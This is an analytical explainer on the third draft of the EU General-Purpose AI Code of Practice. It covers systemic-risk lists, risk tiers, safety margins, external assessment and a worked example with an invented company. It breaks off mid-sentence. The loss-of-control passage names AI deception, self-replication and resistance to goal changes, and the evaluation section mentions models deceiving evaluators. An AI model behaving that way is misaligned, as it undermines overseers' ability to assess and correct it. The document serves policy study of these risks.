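# The third draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (March 2025) and its treatment of systemic risk

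## The AI Act's rules on systemic risk and the first two drafts, to February 2025

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that shows AI companies how to comply with part of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in several rounds and presented the third draft, the last before the final version, on 11 March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes 2 commitments on transparency and copyright for all providers of such models, and another 16 on safety and security that apply only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

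Objections came within a day. Technology lobby groups still had "serious concerns", according to Euronews' *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (2025), and the law firm Slaughter and May listed their main complaints as copyright, transparency and "burdensome" external risk assessments. A separate dispute was over which risks every signatory must assess. The third draft named four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Large-scale illegal discrimination had been on the equivalent list in both earlier drafts, but the drafters moved it to a second list with a weaker duty. Whether the Act allowed this depends on a few lines of its text, and the size of the change depends on what the earlier drafts had required.

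### The law on systemic risk

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way, with or without an alert from a scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

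The Act defines the class relative to the state of the art, so the models it covers change as the technology advances. In practice, classification depends largely on a numerical threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation. The European Commission can change this threshold. It remained in the law after the 2026 amendments, although the Commission describes it as "currently under review".

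Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of models in this class four extra duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must track and report serious incidents, and they must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The fourth duty, which matters most here, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". Article 55 does not list these risks, so the scope of the duty depends on the definition of systemic risk.

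That definition is in Article 3(65), and a risk has to pass three tests to meet it:

- It must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models".
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's provider through the firms that build on the model.

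Discrimination fits the second and third tests well. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, and if many employers or banks build on one biased model, its bias spreads to all of their systems. Discrimination fits the first test less clearly. Much older and weaker software can also discriminate, so the risk is arguably not specific to the most advanced capabilities. A model's reach does not obviously resolve this, because in the definition reach concerns the size of the impact, not the source of the risk.

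Recital 110 of the Act, however, gives good textual support for treating discrimination as a systemic risk. It mentions discrimination twice. It first gives examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It then lists matters to which international approaches have drawn attention, including deliberate misuse and loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; models that copy themselves or train other models; disinformation and harm to privacy; and "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies". But recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation without imposing duties of their own, so Recital 110 does not require every provider to assess discrimination.

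Article 56 of the AI Act says that codes of practice should cover, among other things, "the identification of the type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", so this task fell to the drafters of the Code. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose models, encourages and facilitates such codes. Their measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to lay down common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025.

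### What a signature proves

Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* attributes the reliance on a code until a standard exists to the Act's origins in product safety law, which relies heavily on such standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers, but Article 55 gives no such presumption to a provider that follows a code.

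In the preambles to both early drafts, signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act" and that a gap in the Code does not absolve them of responsibility for systemic risks as they emerge. A risk removed from the Code's mandatory list therefore remains covered by the Act, and a provider could follow the Code fully and still, in principle, fall short of Article 55.

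The benefits of signing are mostly practical. Once the AI Office and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, the Commission will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). Providers that do not sign must show compliance by other adequate means, for instance by analysing the gaps between their measures and the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and model access. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

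In March 2025, the Commission could also give the Code a stronger legal effect by approving it. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, noted that approval would give the Code "general validity" within the EU, and the Commission's timetable mentioned approval as an option. Article 56 as amended in 2026 has no such clause and provides only for the Commission to assess whether a code is adequate and publish the result.

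### The drafters and the consultation

The AI Office selected the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for expertise, experience and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and with an eye to gender and geographic balance. They led four working groups:

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
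| 2. Risk assessment for systemic risk | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Samwald's group was responsible for risk assessment, but the chairs and vice-chairs of groups 2, 3 and 4 jointly signed the introduction to the systemic risk chapter.

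The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an opening plenary on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, including model providers, other industry, rightsholders, civil society and academics. Participants could comment in working group meetings and in writing. Model providers, as the Code's main addressees, also had separate workshops with the chairs. An initial consultation that closed in September 2024 drew 427 submissions, the first draft 354 and the second draft 336.

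Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft and just under four, over Christmas and New Year, to comment on the second. The drafters were also short of time, with five weeks between the two drafts. They warned in the second that unchanged passages were not necessarily settled, because they might not have reached them yet. This is a reason not to read too much into any single phrase in either draft.

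### The risk lists of November and December 2024

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) appeared on 14 November 2024. Its Measure 6 set out a taxonomy of systemic risks, including six types that signatories "will treat" as systemic. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* followed on 19 December and was arranged in 21 commitments. The six types became five "selected systemic risks" in Commitment 3.

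| Subject | First draft (Measure 6.1) | Second draft (Section 3.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | **Cyber offence:** offensive capabilities such as finding or exploiting vulnerabilities | **Cyber offence:** offensive capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical systems |
| Weapons | **Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks:** dual-use science that enables attacks with such weapons | **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** enabling such attacks, for example by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors |
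| Control | **Loss of control:** inability to control powerful autonomous models | **Loss of human oversight:** inability to oversee and control such models, with possible threats to public safety |
| AI research | **Automated use of models for AI research and development:** a faster pace that could make development unpredictable | No separate entry; now an example under loss of human oversight |
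| Manipulation | **Persuasion and manipulation:** includes large-scale disinformation and misinformation, with risks to democratic values and human rights | **Large-scale, harmful manipulation:** risks to fundamental rights or democratic values, specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Discrimination | **Large-scale discrimination:** illegal discrimination of individuals, communities or societies | **Large-scale, illegal discrimination:** discrimination that arises from a model's propensities |

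The second draft reduced the list of systemic risks from six entries to five by merging two of them, without removing any risk. Most entries became narrower, and discrimination changed more than most. The first draft had given it a single line, close to the wording of Recital 110. The second draft tied the risk to a model's propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its capabilities. Its examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and downstream applications that inherit illegal discriminatory patterns from the underlying model. Two notes excluded lawful freedom of expression or of the arts and sciences, and intentional misuse.

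For each risk it identified, including those on the list, a signatory to the second draft would have had to define risk tiers, analyse how the model could create the risk, and compare the result with the tiers. The tiers were to be measurable levels of capability or harm, including one that is unacceptable. A company would therefore have had to say how much large-scale illegal discrimination was too much, and justify its answer.

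Both drafts also dealt with risks outside the main list. The first draft listed six types of systemic risk and added that signatories "may identify further systemic risks", such as major accidents, large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance, or large-scale harm to public health, democratic processes or the environment. The drafters asked readers what criteria should make a risk systemic, which risks deserved priority for the main list, and how the taxonomy should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

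By December that sentence had become a separate list, Section 3.3, headed "Additional risks for consideration". The first entry covered infrastructure and the reliability of systems, including major accidents, harm from malfunction or bias, and dependence on a small number of models. The second covered fundamental rights issues, such as privacy and surveillance, and the illegal or harmful content the drafters had asked about. The third covered other large-scale harms, including those to economic stability, the environment and non-human welfare. The third draft, in March 2025, kept the division between risks that all providers must assess and risks they had less obligation to consider, but changed which risks were in each group and what the second list required.

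The December draft is unclear about whether signatories had to consider the list of additional risks. Under Section 3.3, they "commit to considering" these risks when they look for further systemic risks. Under Commitment 7, which covers the same search, they are only "invited to draw from" them. A signatory that ignored the list would therefore breach the first wording but not the second. The drafters had admitted that they concentrated on individual provisions rather than on making the parts fit together, and this inconsistency looks like a result.

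The second draft also partly answered the question about criteria. Besides the elements of the legal definition, the drafters had considered whether harm could come fast, cascade, be irreversible, or follow from a small number of actors or events. They had also considered whether major international frameworks recognised the risk and whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it. Discrimination fits some of these criteria better than others. It can build up slowly across thousands of ordinary decisions, and much of it depends on how a bank or an employer uses the model, which the provider may not see. The drafters still kept it among the five, and did not explain how they had weighed the criteria against one another.

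In a note at the start of Commitment 3, the AI Office suggested that the lists might ultimately belong in its own guidelines rather than in the Code. It explained that the definition of systemic risk has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that never sign the Code.

### The delay to March 2025

After the second draft, working groups met in the week of 13 January 2025, followed by workshops for providers and member states. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) had scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February. On 21 February, Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025) reported that it was now due at the end of the month or in early March. The first draft had also come later than planned, as MLex's *Draft EU code for AI model providers delayed to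 mid-November* had reported. The third draft appeared on Tuesday 11 March. Written comments were due by 30 March, which left the drafters less than five weeks before the legal deadline of 2 May.

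## How the third draft selects and assesses systemic risks

Appendix 1 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a taxonomy of systemic risks. Every signatory must assess the four risks in its first part, Appendix 1.1:

- Cyber offence: offensive capabilities that could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. Examples are finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, using it in real operations and scaling up attacks.
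- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or increasing the damage they could do.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, particularly over several turns of conversation, so that they make decisions they would not otherwise have made, with significant harm on a large scale. This includes manipulating high-stakes decision makers, large-scale fraud and exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics.
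- Loss of control: an inability to oversee and control autonomous models that could threaten safety or security on a large scale or bring about other systemic risks. Relevant traits include deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals. The entry also covers automated AI research that could unpredictably produce new models without adequate safeguards.

The entry on manipulation changed most. The December draft gave election interference and distorted public discourse as examples. The third draft concentrates on the decisions of the people targeted and puts risks to democratic processes on the second list. But it also sets a low threshold for when the risk exists. A provider has to rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that its model would enable an AI system to use the manipulative or deceptive techniques in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. This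 applies whatever the company that builds or runs the system intends.

Appendix 1.2 lists other types of risk in three groups. Risks to public health, safety or public security include major accidents and threats to critical sectors and infrastructure. Risks to fundamental rights include threats to freedom of expression, non-discrimination and privacy, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Risks to society as a whole include threats to the environment, non-human welfare, financial stability and democratic processes, as well as illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content. Large-scale illegal discrimination, which had its own entry and description in the December draft, is now one example in the fundamental rights group.

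### When a signatory must add another risk

Measure II.3.1 treats the two lists differently. Signatories "shall select" the four risks in Appendix 1.1 for further assessment, with no conditions. A provider must therefore assess its model for cyber offence even if it has good reason to think the model is bad at hacking, although a simple test may then be enough.

A signatory must also select any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee its model will pose, if the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. It considers Appendix 1.2 "as appropriate" and six characteristics in Appendix 1.3: the risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the harm can be large in scale, happen quickly, cascade, be hard to reverse, or result from a few actors or events. The second draft had already used all six characteristics.

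The signatory can also draw on research, experience with similar models, and the views of experts and groups likely to be affected. Appendix 1.4 adds 35 possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to use tools and its number of users.

A signatory that foresees another systemic risk, and finds it specific to high-impact capabilities, must therefore assess it. Other parts of the draft are less strict. The title of Appendix 1.2 describes its entries as risks "for potential consideration", and the drafters' note below it refers to "additional risks that providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The measure should carry more weight because it contains the commitment, while the note only explains what the drafters changed. A provider could still cite the note in its favour, which helps explain why people later disputed whether the second list was optional.

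The six characteristics also differ in weight. Five only guide the signatory's judgement, since the draft sets no minimum number that a risk must have. The other, specificity to advanced capabilities, is a condition in its own right. It is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which the Code's glossary adopts, and the draft repeats it in Appendix 1.3 and Measure II.3.1.

The signatory decides whether a risk meets this condition. It must explain its selection in the Model Report, the document in which it tells the AI Office about a model's risks and its reasons for releasing the model. The explanation must describe the signatory's efforts to select other systemic risks, so it has to at least consider them.

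### Scenarios, tiers and forecasts

To illustrate the rest of the procedure, suppose a company called Halden is developing a model, H2, and has to assess it for cyber offence. Halden and its figures are invented.

Under Measure II.3.2, Halden must write at least one risk scenario for each risk it selects. A scenario describes the sources of the risk and the pathway by which the model could lead to harm, and it must account for foreseeable misuse. In Halden's scenario, a criminal group gets around H2's safeguards, uses the model to find flaws in the control software of several power companies, and cuts off electricity to a large city. The sources include H2's hacking skills, its autonomy and how easily users can remove its safeguards. The second draft already asked signatories to analyse pathways and sources, but the third draft added the separate scenario step and the minimum of one scenario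 per risk.

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, based its template *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the third draft. The template shows how detailed risk scenarios can be. One of its six cyber scenarios is an attack on a power grid that causes outages of more than a week and at least $10 billion in damage.

Measure II.1.2 also requires Halden to decide how much of each selected risk it will accept. Halden must set out these acceptance criteria in its Safety and Security Framework, the standing document on how it assesses and limits systemic risk. For the four risks in Appendix 1.1, the criteria must include measurable risk tiers, including at least one that is unacceptable. Halden must justify each tier and link it to a harmful outcome. It must also describe the measures that would reduce the risk, how they might fail, and the conditions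 under which it would stop developing or selling the model.

The third draft includes a sample tier for cyber offence to show how a tier is structured, without endorsing its content. A model reaches this tier if it can carry out cyberattacks entirely by itself, on the scale of a well-funded state hacking unit, at roughly the cost of human experts or less. Before a model reaches the tier, the provider needs security that meets SL4, the fourth of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the sample, such security does not yet exist.

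Halden adopts the sample but must make the tier measurable. It builds 20 simulated company networks and decides that H2 reaches the tier if it can take over at least 16 of them (80%) without human help, at a cost of no more than €40,000 per network, which is what a human team would charge. The draft does not prescribe the test, the 80% threshold or the price limit.

Providers also have a lot of freedom over the safeguards they attach to a tier, so two companies could describe the same danger in nearly the same words and protect against it quite differently. METR's template has almost the same unacceptable tier as the drafters' sample, but requires only SL3 security before a developer builds a model that reaches that tier. SL3 is the minimum that the third draft already sets for all models with systemic risk.

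The third draft loosens the rules on tiers. The second draft had required tiers for every identified risk and, where possible, a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third draft requires tiers only for the four risks because, as stakeholders had argued, they may not suit others. It also drops the common scale, because that conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. This makes it harder for the AI Office to compare providers. For example, a rival of Halden's could set its limit at 95%, or use an easier or harder test. The loss is limited, though, because the words "where possible" had already allowed providers to avoid a common scale.

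The argument that tiers may not suit other risks is only partly convincing. METR calls its own sample tier for harmful manipulation "vague" and leaves the scenarios for that risk blank. Signatories must still write a measurable tier for manipulation because it is one of the four risks. So the difficulty of measuring a risk does not fully explain why a company must set a tier for manipulation but not for discrimination.

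Measure II.1.3 requires Halden to estimate when it will first have a model with the capabilities in each tier it has not yet reached, so that there is time to prepare safeguards. Halden should give ranges or probabilities where it can, along with its assumptions and uncertainty. Its previous model took over 4 of the 20 networks. Halden estimates a 15% chance that H2 will reach 16 and a 60% chance that H2's successor will, assuming that Halden uses four times as much computation for each new model. The second draft required forecasts for all tiers, including those defined by outcomes such as economic damage. The third draft limits the requirement to capabilities, after stakeholders pointed out that outcomes are harder to predict, and now lets companies use joint forecasts from industry groups.

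### Estimates and evaluations

Halden must then measure how much risk H2 poses. Measure II.4.1 allows numbers, descriptions or both, as long as Halden can compare the result with its acceptance criteria. For the four risks, Halden must make its best efforts to use risk indicators, which are quantitative measures of how close a model is to a tier. Halden's indicator is the share of networks that H2 takes over. Halden could also estimate the probability and cost of a blackout, but it would have much less evidence for those figures.

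Most of the evidence comes from model evaluations, although Halden must also gather information that does not depend on H2, such as data on past incidents and research on similar models. Measures II.4.4 to II.4.11 set the standards for evaluations. The main ones are these:

- Evaluations must use state-of-the-art methods. If a simple but rigorous test conclusively rules out a given level of risk, the provider does not need a more elaborate one.
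- Results for the AI Office must be as rigorous as a paper that a major machine learning conference or a leading scientific journal would accept. A small company that cannot manage this can agree on an alternative with the AI Office.
- Evaluators must try to bring out the most that the model can do, for instance by giving it tools or removing its safeguards. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives them.
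- Tests must reflect how people will use the model, including the AI systems that companies are likely to build with it and, where relevant, the major European languages.
- Teams need technical and subject expertise, enough computing power and adequate access to the model. They also need enough time, and at least 20 business days "could" indicate this for most risks and methods.

The 20 days are therefore an example, not a minimum. A provider could justify less time for an established test of a familiar risk, and might need more for a new one. The second draft had no such figure but set numerical targets elsewhere. For the highest risk tiers, for instance, it suggested that engineering hours spent on bringing out a model's capabilities should average 75% of those spent on the company's largest project outside safety. The third draft removed this target because it did not suit the size and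 structure of many providers and would have been insufficient anyway.

Signatories must also do exploratory work, including open-ended testing with outside experts or members of the public, where they need it to assess risk effectively. This could uncover risks that a company had not listed. Larger companies must share methods and tools with others where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks of their own models, but they do not have to share test data.

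Halden's team spends 25 business days testing H2 with its safeguards removed. The model takes control of 13 of the 20 networks at an average cost of €30,000. This 65% success rate is below the 80% limit, but the result depends on how well the simulated networks represent real ones. METR's template includes a similar warning that scores on the public benchmarks it suggests for cyber offence do not translate clearly into a capacity for real-world harm.

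### Safety margins and the decision to proceed

Measure II.4.12 requires a "sufficiently wide" safety margin that allows for capabilities the evaluators failed to bring out, general uncertainty, and improvements to the model after release. The third draft adds the past accuracy of similar assessments to this list. It also clarifies that a provider can use a qualitative margin, such as a cautious choice of milestones, where it cannot calculate a numerical one.

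Halden chooses a margin of 20 percentage points. Adding it to the measured 65% gives 85%, which is above the 80% limit, so Halden has to treat the risk as unacceptable. With a margin of 10 points, the total would have been 75% and H2 would have passed. Halden's own choice of margin therefore decides the outcome. Halden must explain the margin in its Model Report, but the draft has no formula for checking whether 10 points would have been too few.

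Commitment II.5 now requires Halden to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, following the steps in its Framework. Halden can add safeguards or decide not to release H2. If the model were already on the market, Halden would have to restrict, withdraw or recall it, or deal with the risk in some other way. Training H2 to refuse hacking requests would not be enough, because someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. Halden's tier requires SL4 security, which is not available, so Halden needs to keep H2 below that tier.

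Halden removes hacking material from the training data, trains the model again and repeats the analysis, as the draft requires. The new version takes control of 10 of the 20 networks, or 50%. With the margin, the figure is 70%, so the risk is acceptable by Halden's criteria. The company must still consider whether the remaining risk warrants further safeguards. It must also use its best efforts to release the model in stages where necessary to control the risk. Halden decides to start with a small group of vetted customers and to widen access if monitoring finds no serious misuse.

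The second draft put the comparison with risk tiers and the decision on release in separate commitments. The third draft merges them, so that the decision follows directly from the comparison.

### Discrimination under the conditional rule

Suppose Halden also finds that H2 ranks job applicants with foreign-sounding names below equally qualified ones, and that several large recruitment firms plan to use the model. The second draft would have required Halden to assess this as large-scale illegal discrimination, but under the third, Halden first has to decide whether Measure II.3.1 requires it to select the risk.

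Halden could hardly argue that the risk is unforeseeable, because it has its own test results and knows its customers' plans. Appendix 1.2 mentions non-discrimination, and Appendix 1.4 lists discriminatory bias among the possible sources of systemic risk. The potential impact is also large. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes how bias in one leading model could spread through hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

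Discrimination is most likely to fail the condition that a risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. Halden could point out that much simpler recruitment software can have the same bias, and that bias is a propensity, whereas the condition refers to capabilities. On this strict reading, Halden would not have to select discrimination as a systemic risk, however many people H2 might affect.

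It is also reasonable to read the draft more broadly, so that a risk is specific to a model's advanced capabilities if they make it substantially worse, even if weaker models pose a milder version of it. An employer might let H2 read applications, conduct interviews and choose candidates by itself, which it would never let a simple filter do. H2's bias would then affect so many decisions because of its advanced capabilities. The draft does not settle which reading is right.

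The strict reading fits the words "specific to" better, but it would also exclude risks that the drafters kept. Hacker and colleagues name manipulation and discrimination as harms that can come from a wide range of models, not only the most advanced. They see this as a fault in the Act's definition, and argue that large-scale discrimination can destabilise institutions even though the definition excludes it. Loss of control depends partly on propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, rather than on capabilities alone. But Appendix 1.1 lists both manipulation and loss of control, so signatories don't have to show that either risk meets the condition.

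If Halden selects discrimination, it must write a scenario, set acceptance criteria, estimate the risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. But it does not have to define tiers, make the forecasts that depend on them, or make best efforts to find a quantitative indicator. Its criterion could be a panel's judgement that the bias is not serious, provided it justifies this in its Framework.

If Halden does not select discrimination, none of these steps apply, and it only has to explain its choice in the Model Report. The AI Office could disagree, and the Act's own duty to assess systemic risks would still apply, but Halden could defend its decision with the wording of the Code. METR's template, which suggests how a Framework might look in practice, covers only the four mandatory risks. However, METR wrote it with catastrophic risks in mind, and nobody had reviewed it for legal compliance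 with the Code.

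## Fewer commitments: what the third draft merged, dropped and added

The second draft had 21 commitments, 19 of them only for models with systemic risk. The third has 18, and 16 of those are only for such models. The European Commission called this "a more streamlined structure". A comparison of the two texts supports that description, because most of the reduction comes from merging. The two commitments for all providers, on documentation and copyright, are still there. Of the other 19, 16 have a direct successor and three no longer stand alone:

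- The taxonomy of risks (Commitment 3) became Appendix 1.
- Evidence collection (Commitment 10) became part of risk analysis. The drafters' notes do not mention this merger, but all 12 of its measures reappear in the same order as Measures II.4.3 to II.4.14.
- Decisions on development and deployment (Commitment 13) mostly joined the commitment on whether a risk is acceptable. The conditions for stopping work on a model moved to the rules on the Framework.

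Merging sometimes made a duty stricter. For example, companies previously had only to describe in the Framework "whether and how" they would release a model in stages, but the third draft requires them to make best efforts to do so.

The number of measures on systemic risk rose from 52 to 62, not counting the taxonomy. Part of the increase comes from layout, because the second draft had not divided some long commitments into measures, including the one on serious incidents. Neither count is a good guide to how strict a draft is, so any weakening has to be found in the wording of the individual duties.

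### What the drafters loosened

These are the six clearest cases, with the reasons that the drafters gave in the European Commission's third draft:

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Drafters' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key performance indicators (KPIs) | 49 suggested indicators for models with systemic risk, about half with numerical targets | None | Companies could game many of them |
| Re-evaluation after release | At least every six months | When a material change undermines the case for release | Avoids unnecessary work |
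| Monitoring after retirement | Required of providers of open-source models | Not required | Hard to do, especially for open-weight models, and a poor use of resources |
| Adherence assessment | Six months after release | No separate assessment | Too much paperwork for the benefit |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protections under the EU's whistleblower directive | No retaliation; yearly notice of any AI Office mailbox | Restating the directive could create legal ambiguity |
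| Publication | Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents | Only where necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk | Closer to the AI Act |

The KPIs were the most visible loss. techUK's *EU's AI Code of Practice* (Maiziere, 2025) described their removal as a major change. But the second draft had labelled them "potential", and the drafters later explained that the ones on company management were never meant to be compulsory, although some stakeholders had assumed they were. Many KPIs would also have been easy to meet without making a model any safer. One was for larger companies to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research, which a company could achieve partly by relabelling existing work. Another was to share guidance with ten relevant parties, which a company could do even if those parties made little use of it.

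Other dropped indicators would have been more useful. One set a target of reproducing half of the evaluations for the highest risk tier, which would have given the AI Office a figure to compare across companies. The third draft instead requires larger companies to explain in the Model Report why each evaluation is state of the art, valid and reproducible. These explanations are harder to game than a percentage, but also harder to compare across companies.

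The more important change is the end of six-monthly re-evaluation. The second draft required companies to reassess a released model at least every six months, and suggested repeating all evaluations for the highest risk tier each time. The third draft requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that a material change has materially undermined its case for treating the risk as acceptable. Examples include a significant change in capabilities, better evaluation methods, a serious incident, and new information from the company's own use of the model.

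A company must review the risks continuously, so it can't avoid an update by failing to look for changes. But it decides for itself whether a change is large enough to require an update. Several changes could each be too small to require one, yet together make the model much more dangerous. A fixed date for updates would have forced the company to consider them together.

The third draft dropped the adherence assessment, a check six months after release of whether a company had done what it promised in its Framework and Model Report. Providers had objected to it especially strongly. An updated Model Report must still cover whether the company followed its Framework, but nobody has to check this if nothing triggers an update. The company must also still assess whether the Framework itself is adequate, but every 12 months instead of every six, or sooner if a material change requires it.

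In return, the third draft requires more information about models still in development. Within four weeks of notifying the AI Office that a model meets or will meet the condition for systemic risk, a company must describe its plans for building the model, the risks it has identified, its forecasts and its planned safeguards. The second draft required only an assessment of the Framework at that point. If significant risks arise during development, for instance because AI is making the company's researchers five times as productive, the company may also have to send updates before release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, welcomed this early sharing of information.

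Dropping the duty to monitor retired models affects fewer companies, because the second draft had already allowed most providers to stop. That draft still required monitoring for open-source models, with some reason, because people can keep using copies of a model long after its developer withdraws it. But the developer may have little way to see how people use those copies, so the drafters' practical objection is fair. Companies must still protect a retired model's weights until they securely delete them or decide to release them.

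### Whistleblowers and publication

The second draft committed companies with more than 50 employees to follow the EU's whistleblower directive and listed its main requirements, such as confidential reporting channels, a reply within seven days and feedback within three months. The third draft moves this list to a proposed recital. The commitment no longer mentions whistleblowing channels, although Maiziere's summary still included them among providers' duties.

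The directive binds the companies it covers regardless of the Code, so their employees keep its legal protection. They do lose the Code's additional promise of that protection and its suggested extras, such as anonymous channels specifically for concerns about these models. Workers at smaller companies gain, because the second draft only encouraged their employers to protect them, whereas every signatory now promises not to retaliate against any worker who gives the authorities information about systemic risks. That promise doesn't cover a worker who raises such a concern only with a manager.

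The second draft required every signatory to publish at least its Framework and Model Reports, or similar documents such as model cards, with sensitive details removed. The third draft requires signatories to publish information only where this is necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risks effectively, so a signatory that sees no such need can keep both documents private.

The AI Office still receives unredacted copies, so the change mainly affects outside researchers and the public. The drafters noted that publication was already common industry practice. Companies are therefore less likely to stop publishing immediately, but the old duty would also have added little work for most of them.

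### External assessment before release

The drafters mostly made the Code stricter on external assessment, one of the industry groups' main complaints. Under the second draft, a company needed outside assessors for a risk it had identified only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself.

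Before a company releases a model, the third draft instead requires independent external assessors to examine every systemic risk the company has selected, unless the model as a whole qualifies for an exemption. The duty begins on 2 November 2025, three months after the Act's rules for general-purpose models take effect. The drafters added this grace period because stakeholders had argued there were not yet enough capable evaluators.

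Halden's H2 is clearly better at hacking than its predecessor. Suppose it is no better than existing models at helping to make biological weapons, and Halden has its own biologists. The second draft would have required outside assessors for cyber offence but not for biological risks. The third requires them for all four mandatory risks, and for discrimination too if Halden has selected that risk.

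A model is exempt if it is "safely derived" from another model or "similarly safe". To be safely derived, it must come directly from an earlier model, for instance through compression or further training. The earlier model must already be on the market, must have passed the Code's risk assessment and must have shown no material safety or security flaws. The company must also know it well, which the draft assumes for a company's own models and for fully open-source ones. Finally, the new model must meet three conditions:

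- It scores no higher than the original on state-of-the-art tests of general capability, apart from a negligible margin of error.
- The company has made no changes that it intends or can reasonably expect to increase capabilities relevant to systemic risk, or to weaken safeguards.
- The company foresees no new or different risk scenarios.

A smaller, compressed version of H2 could meet all three, but a version that Halden trained further to find software flaws could not. The drafters worried that a broader definition could open a "big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback on this definition.

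To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a company compares its new model with another that it knows well and that is already on the market. The new model doesn't have to be derived from the other one, but it must have equal or lower scores for the relevant capabilities and risks, no additional capabilities or types of input and output, and no new risk scenarios. This makes the exemption hard to use for a company's most advanced new model, which will normally outperform the previous one. A competitor's closed model is also hard to use for the comparison, because the company would need to know about its architecture and safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise concluded that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves.

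Two weaknesses remain. A comparison model that was on the market before 2 May 2025 need not have gone through the Code's process, so a company could compare its new model with one that no outsider had assessed. The third draft also drops lack of in-house expertise as a separate reason for bringing in outsiders. A company with little knowledge of biology can therefore skip external assessment for a similarly safe model, although it needs qualified people to make the comparison.

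A company that needs an assessor must make its best efforts to find one, for example by starting early and keeping a public call open for at least two weeks. The assessor must either be recognised by the AI Office or have relevant expertise and adequate information security. A company can turn down candidates who refuse to protect its confidential information, even if this leaves it without an assessor.

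A company that fails to find an assessor can still release its model. The second draft would have let the company rely on its own assessment and explain why. The third also requires it to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For instance, Halden could widen its safety margin from 20 to 25 percentage points, and H2 would still pass, at 75% against a limit of 80%. The third draft does not specify how much weight a missing assessment should have.

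After releasing a model, companies must run a research programme that gives suitable outsiders access to it and to versions without some of its safeguards. The programme must provide free credits for non-commercial research on systemic risks. Companies must not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and can normally ask them for at most 30 days' notice before they publish, down from the 60 suggested in the second draft.

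### Serious incidents

The second draft required companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", the Act's own phrase, but set no deadlines. The drafters adapted deadlines from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Except in exceptional circumstances, a company must send a first report within:

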